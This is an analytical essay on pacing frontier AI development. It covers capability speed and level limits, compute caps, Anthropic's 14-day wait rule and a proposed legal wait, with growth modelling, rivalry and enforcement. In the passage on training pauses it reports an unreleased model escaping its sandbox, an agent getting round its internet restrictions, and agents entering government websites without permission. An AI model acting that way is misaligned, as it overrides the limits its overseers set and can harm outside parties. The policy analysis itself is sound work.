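Limiting the speed of capability growth gives developers more time to improve safeguards, while limiting the level of capability can make further growth depend on those improvements. Suppose a company's models score 150 on some index, and its safeguards are adequate up to 160. Each year, capability rises by 20 points and the level the safeguards can handle rises by 5. Without a limit, capability overtakes the safeguards after eight months. Halving the speed of capability growth delays this to two years. A level limit that rises only as the safeguards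 improve prevents it for as long as the limit holds, even if capability growth would otherwise compound.

But a level limit requires someone to know that the safeguards are adequate up to 160. A speed limit can help even when nobody knows where the danger begins, and it is easier to measure with the figures now available. Kaplan warns that companies calculate their losses on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled also compares slopes. Setting the same level limit for every company would require a common test.

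Companies could also limit the speed of progress by restricting research inputs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let companies relabel capability research as something else. Such a cap could cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so companies would have no incentive to shift computing power from one to the other. It would not prevent gains from algorithms that use the same computing power more efficiently.

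The cap would also have to be tight. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. If the multiple is ten, a company that gives up half its computing power falls only 0.3 of a step behind. Withholding finished models from the public does not slow capability growth, because the company can keep developing them internally.

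A level limit has a similar loophole. While a company waits below the limit, it can keep testing better training methods on small models. When the limit rises, it can apply them all at once and reach the new limit before anyone has studied the models in between. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce such jumps, as would a speed limit that applies below each level limit.

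## A waiting period before a new model may improve the next one

On 30 November 2026, a few hours before OpenAI published its plan for capability limits, Anthropic's chief executive called for a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The wait would slow the self-improvement loop without weakening it. Anthropic is adopting a shorter wait of its own.

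### The 14-day rule and the proposed law

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he said the wait may become longer, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

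The legal wait would apply to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, models would build their successors without any human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. He presents the wait as a principled way to draw a line between these extremes.

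However, the wait bars all capability research with the new model for a time and then permits all of it, without separating safe uses from dangerous ones. Anthropic's version also ends on a set date, regardless of what staff have learned about the model. The wait is a gain limit without a threshold test, although an agency with the power to extend the legal wait could add one.

### Two companies that delayed training

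Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

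OpenAI has paused training twice because of failures. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The second pause, which SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge, dates to 20 September, covered training, evaluation and tool use by the company's top models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* lists the incidents behind it. An agent on a search task had found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, user images had leaked, and agents had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI says the second pause seriously hurt its competitive position. It is unclear whether that pause is still in force.

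OpenAI's halt was a conservative fallback and Anthropic's delay was a precaution, but each moved the schedule back only once. If the loop amplifies improvements, growth resumes at its old rate after a single delay. A wait in every cycle lowers the growth rate.

### How a delay changes the growth rate

Burtsev's model shows by how much. Its recursive reproduction number is

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the potential feedback, meaning how strongly a gain in capability could raise later research productivity. The share of it that survives evaluation, training and deployment is χ, so χa is the realised feedback. The rate at which research gets harder as capability rises is σ. Burtsev then follows a small disturbance, such as an unexpected improvement, and finds that its growth rate λ satisfies

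λ + h = hR e^(−λτ).

The delay τ is the time between a gain in capability and the faster research it leads to. The rate h is how fast research productivity would fall without feedback, and it rises with the pace of research. At the boundary between growth and decay, the growth rate λ is zero, so the exponential equals 1 and τ drops out. The boundary is therefore R = 1, regardless of the length of the delay.

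When research throughput is very high, λ is small compared with h, and the equation reduces to

λ = ln(R)/τ.

The disturbance is then multiplied by R every τ days. Burtsev uses half a year as the reference delay. The table compares this with a 60-day cycle. It assumes that R = 1.5 in both cases and that the wait adds its full length to the cycle.

| Wait added | 60-day cycle: doubling time | 60-day cycle: growth in a year | Half-year cycle: doubling time | Half-year cycle: growth in a year |
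|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103 days | 11.8 times | 312 days | 2.3 times |
| 14 days | 127 days | 7.4 times | 336 days | 2.1 times |
| 60 days | 205 days | 3.4 times | 415 days | 1.8 times |
| 90 days | 256 days | 2.7 times | 466 days | 1.7 times |

A waiting period has the greatest effect when the loop is fastest, which is also when people most need the time. Even 14 days makes a noticeable difference in a fast loop but little in a slow one, and less still if research throughput is low. Suppose productivity would halve every year without feedback. With a 60-day cycle, the disturbance would then double in about 2.3 years. Adding 14 days would lengthen the doubling time by about four weeks, and adding 90 days would lengthen it to 2.8 years.

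The disturbance keeps growing in every row of the table, but reducing the feedback can stop the growth. A 20% cut in realised feedback would lower R from 1.5 to 1.2 and lengthen the doubling time in the 60-day cycle to 228 days, about the same effect as a 73-day wait. A 40% cut would lower R to 0.9, and the disturbance would halve about every 395 days. A company could make such a cut by limiting how many AI-designed changes go into the next model, but it would lose some good changes.

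*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is more like the small share of neutrons that the fuel releases late, which lengthen the average time between generations of fission and give the operators time to move the rods. A control rod, by contrast, absorbs neutrons so that each fission causes fewer new fissions, which corresponds to lowering R.

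Waiting also delays a dangerous stage rather than letting a company skip it. In Burtsev's scenarios, R rises as AI takes over more of the research process, then falls below 1 as the remaining improvements become harder to find. Both changes depend on the level of capability rather than the date. A new research method can start another period of amplification.

The value of 1.5 is only an illustration. Burtsev points out that nobody has directly measured the feedback or how fast research is getting harder, and that rapid progress is not enough to show that R is above 1. A company's R can also rise above 1 while its progress still looks ordinary.

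### Older models keep working

The doubling times describe how an extra improvement or a fault spreads. The wait slows research as a whole much less, because the previous model keeps working. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

w(1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With s = 1.2, the old model needs 14 days for work that the new one would have done in 11.7, so the schedule slips by 2.3 days.

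| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The cost rises with the speed-up each model brings, so a fixed wait restrains large jumps more than small ones.

These figures strengthen Häggström's main objection, that 14 days is far too short. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control and that no progress happens during the waits, so six waits would gain 84 days. He calls the second assumption generous, and the figures in the table support him. If each model makes research 1.2 times as fast, six waits gain only 14 days in total under Anthropic's rule, and 60 to 90 days under the proposed law, whose waits are 60 to 90 days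 each. If each model doubles the speed, the totals are 42 days and 180 to 270 days.

A waiting period can also overlap with existing delays. If a company would have spent ten days testing a new model before giving it to researchers, a 14-day rule adds only four days. In the 60-day loop with R = 1.5, the doubling time would rise from 103 days to 109 instead of 127. Meanwhile, staff can give the older model better tools and instructions, which would recover some of the lost speed.

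The wait may still be long enough to catch a serious fault. Safety teams can work with the new model for two weeks before capability researchers do, and some faults show up within hours, though others take longer to find. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's data on the pace of research. That was a different kind of question, but a review of that length would fit into a 90-day wait and not a 14-day one. The wait helps only if someone can keep the model out of capability research when the tests go badly.

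### One company's wait and its rivals' loops

Research results travel between companies through publications, shared software, new hires and access to the same models. Burtsev represents this spread with a table of feedback values, one for each company's effect on itself and on every other company. The joint reproduction number is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the fastest-growing pattern of disturbances increases each round.

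Suppose two companies each have internal feedback of 0.7 and a transfer of 0.4 to the other, both measured relative to how fast research gets harder. Each company's internal feedback is below 1, so its improvements would fade if it were alone. But if both have a disturbance of size 1, each receives 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, for a total of 1.1, and the disturbances keep growing. Burtsev states this result for a network without delays. Delays change the speed of growth but not the boundary between fading and growth, for the same reason as in a single company.

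Suppose research throughput is high and every path takes 60 days. The joint disturbance then doubles about every 436 days. If one company adds a 90-day wait to its internal path, the doubling time rises to about 629 days. If both companies do, it rises to about 847 days. One company's wait adds almost half as much to the doubling time as both waits together, but the joint value stays at 1.1 in every case.

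One company acting alone can bring the joint value below 1. It could cut its internal feedback by a third, from 0.7 to below 0.47. A cut to 0.5 would not be enough, because the joint value would still be 1.01. Or it could halve what its rival learns from it, which would lower the joint value to 0.98.

This gives some support to Anthropic's argument for redacting the causes of its research speed-up. But secrecy conflicts with Amodei's strategy of publishing Anthropic's safety methods so that competitors adopt them, because a method that makes models more reliable may also make them better researchers. The model treats all transfer alike, so it cannot show which results a company should publish.

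In Burtsev's simulations, three open, closely connected laboratories went from the model's lower threshold for advanced AI to its higher one in 2.8 years. They did so although each had a gain below 1 on its own and research effort was 20% below the reference level. Three closed laboratories, one with a gain of exactly 1, took 6.1 years. All the inputs are illustrative, but the comparison shows why a regulator would have to look at the whole industry as well as at each company.

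### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

The wait has less to slow if improvements already fade from one cycle to the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that they do, though not by a wide margin. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues take both to grow about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. The figure of 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch index. Each index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

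Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when coding agents arrived, and ln(4)/16 is about 0.09. At 9%, the loop would have 56% of the strength it needs. However, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the loop has only 28% of the strength it needs.

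Other inputs could reverse the conclusion. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If so, and if research effort grows at the same rate as before, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. If research effort grew sixfold a year and algorithmic efficiency still grew threefold, the requirement would rise to 25%.

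The writer and technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In the formula of Cunningham and colleagues, that shortfall would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Such a small gain is plausible, because METR's survey of technical workers, which the paper also cites, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would make the loop about 3.6 to 7 times too weak. However, the survey covered many kinds of technical work, and people at AI companies may gain more.

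A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Suppose training requires two processes that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however efficient that process becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* also predicts that a self-improving AI will face speed limits at first, because building a model takes many specialist jobs, some harder to automate than others.

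These estimates suggest the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but they are too uncertain to rule out that it already can. Because the gain per index point has been rising, it makes sense to set up a waiting rule now, while it has little downside, and to lengthen the wait if the feedback grows. But Cunningham and colleagues' condition has no delay term, so the rule could not keep the loop below the threshold.

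### Rivals

Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt it without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", known in the debate as SURA.

Amodei argues for moving together because the race is close. He calls the six-week training delay "very substantial", since only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Logan Kilpatrick, a manager there, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

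How much time a company loses by waiting alone depends on how much each new model speeds up its research. If each model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets the company back 15 days per generation, and a three-month lead over a rival that does not wait would last six generations. If each model doubles the speed, the lead would last two. Anthropic could therefore wait longer than 14 days without losing much time if its models still brought only modest speed-ups. The argument for waiting only if others also wait becomes stronger as each model speeds up research more.

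Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China, mainly export controls on chips, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests. A six-month lead would last through four 90-day waits if each new model doubled the speed of research, so the proposed law would not eliminate it immediately. The lead could still run out within a few years if the law never covered Chinese companies.

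### Enforcement

Amodei argues that self-regulation by large technology companies is not enough, and that only a law can make the whole industry comply. His proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. He wants outside evaluators to work inside these companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. States could set stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

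Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that this makes the regulator the single point of failure. Le Pogam argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not explain how to align the officials who could shut it down. This objection applies to any agency that can extend the wait at its discretion. Le Pogam also expects that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let the current leaders write the rules and keep newcomers out. That concern is weaker for a wait than for most regulation, because a wait would not bind smaller companies until they caught up with the leaders.

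The evaluators may also get less access than the proposal provides for. Thezvi reports that companies have given outsiders some access but not the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator checking a waiting period would need to know which model did each piece of research and what the research was for. Computer logs can show which model did the research, but often not its purpose. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work and still improve the model's successor, so the safety exemption could become the main way to get around the rule.

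The timing of the wait leaves two more gaps. Anthropic's wait starts when training ends, and the announcement does not make clear whether researchers may use an unfinished version before then. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. A law could close both gaps by starting the wait when any version is first used internally and by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait.

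### Slowing down or stopping

Some critics want AI companies to stop rather than wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

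Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The missing explanation matters more for the waiting period. Anthropic has said how long it will wait, but it has not set a date, measurement or threshold for the promise to stop.
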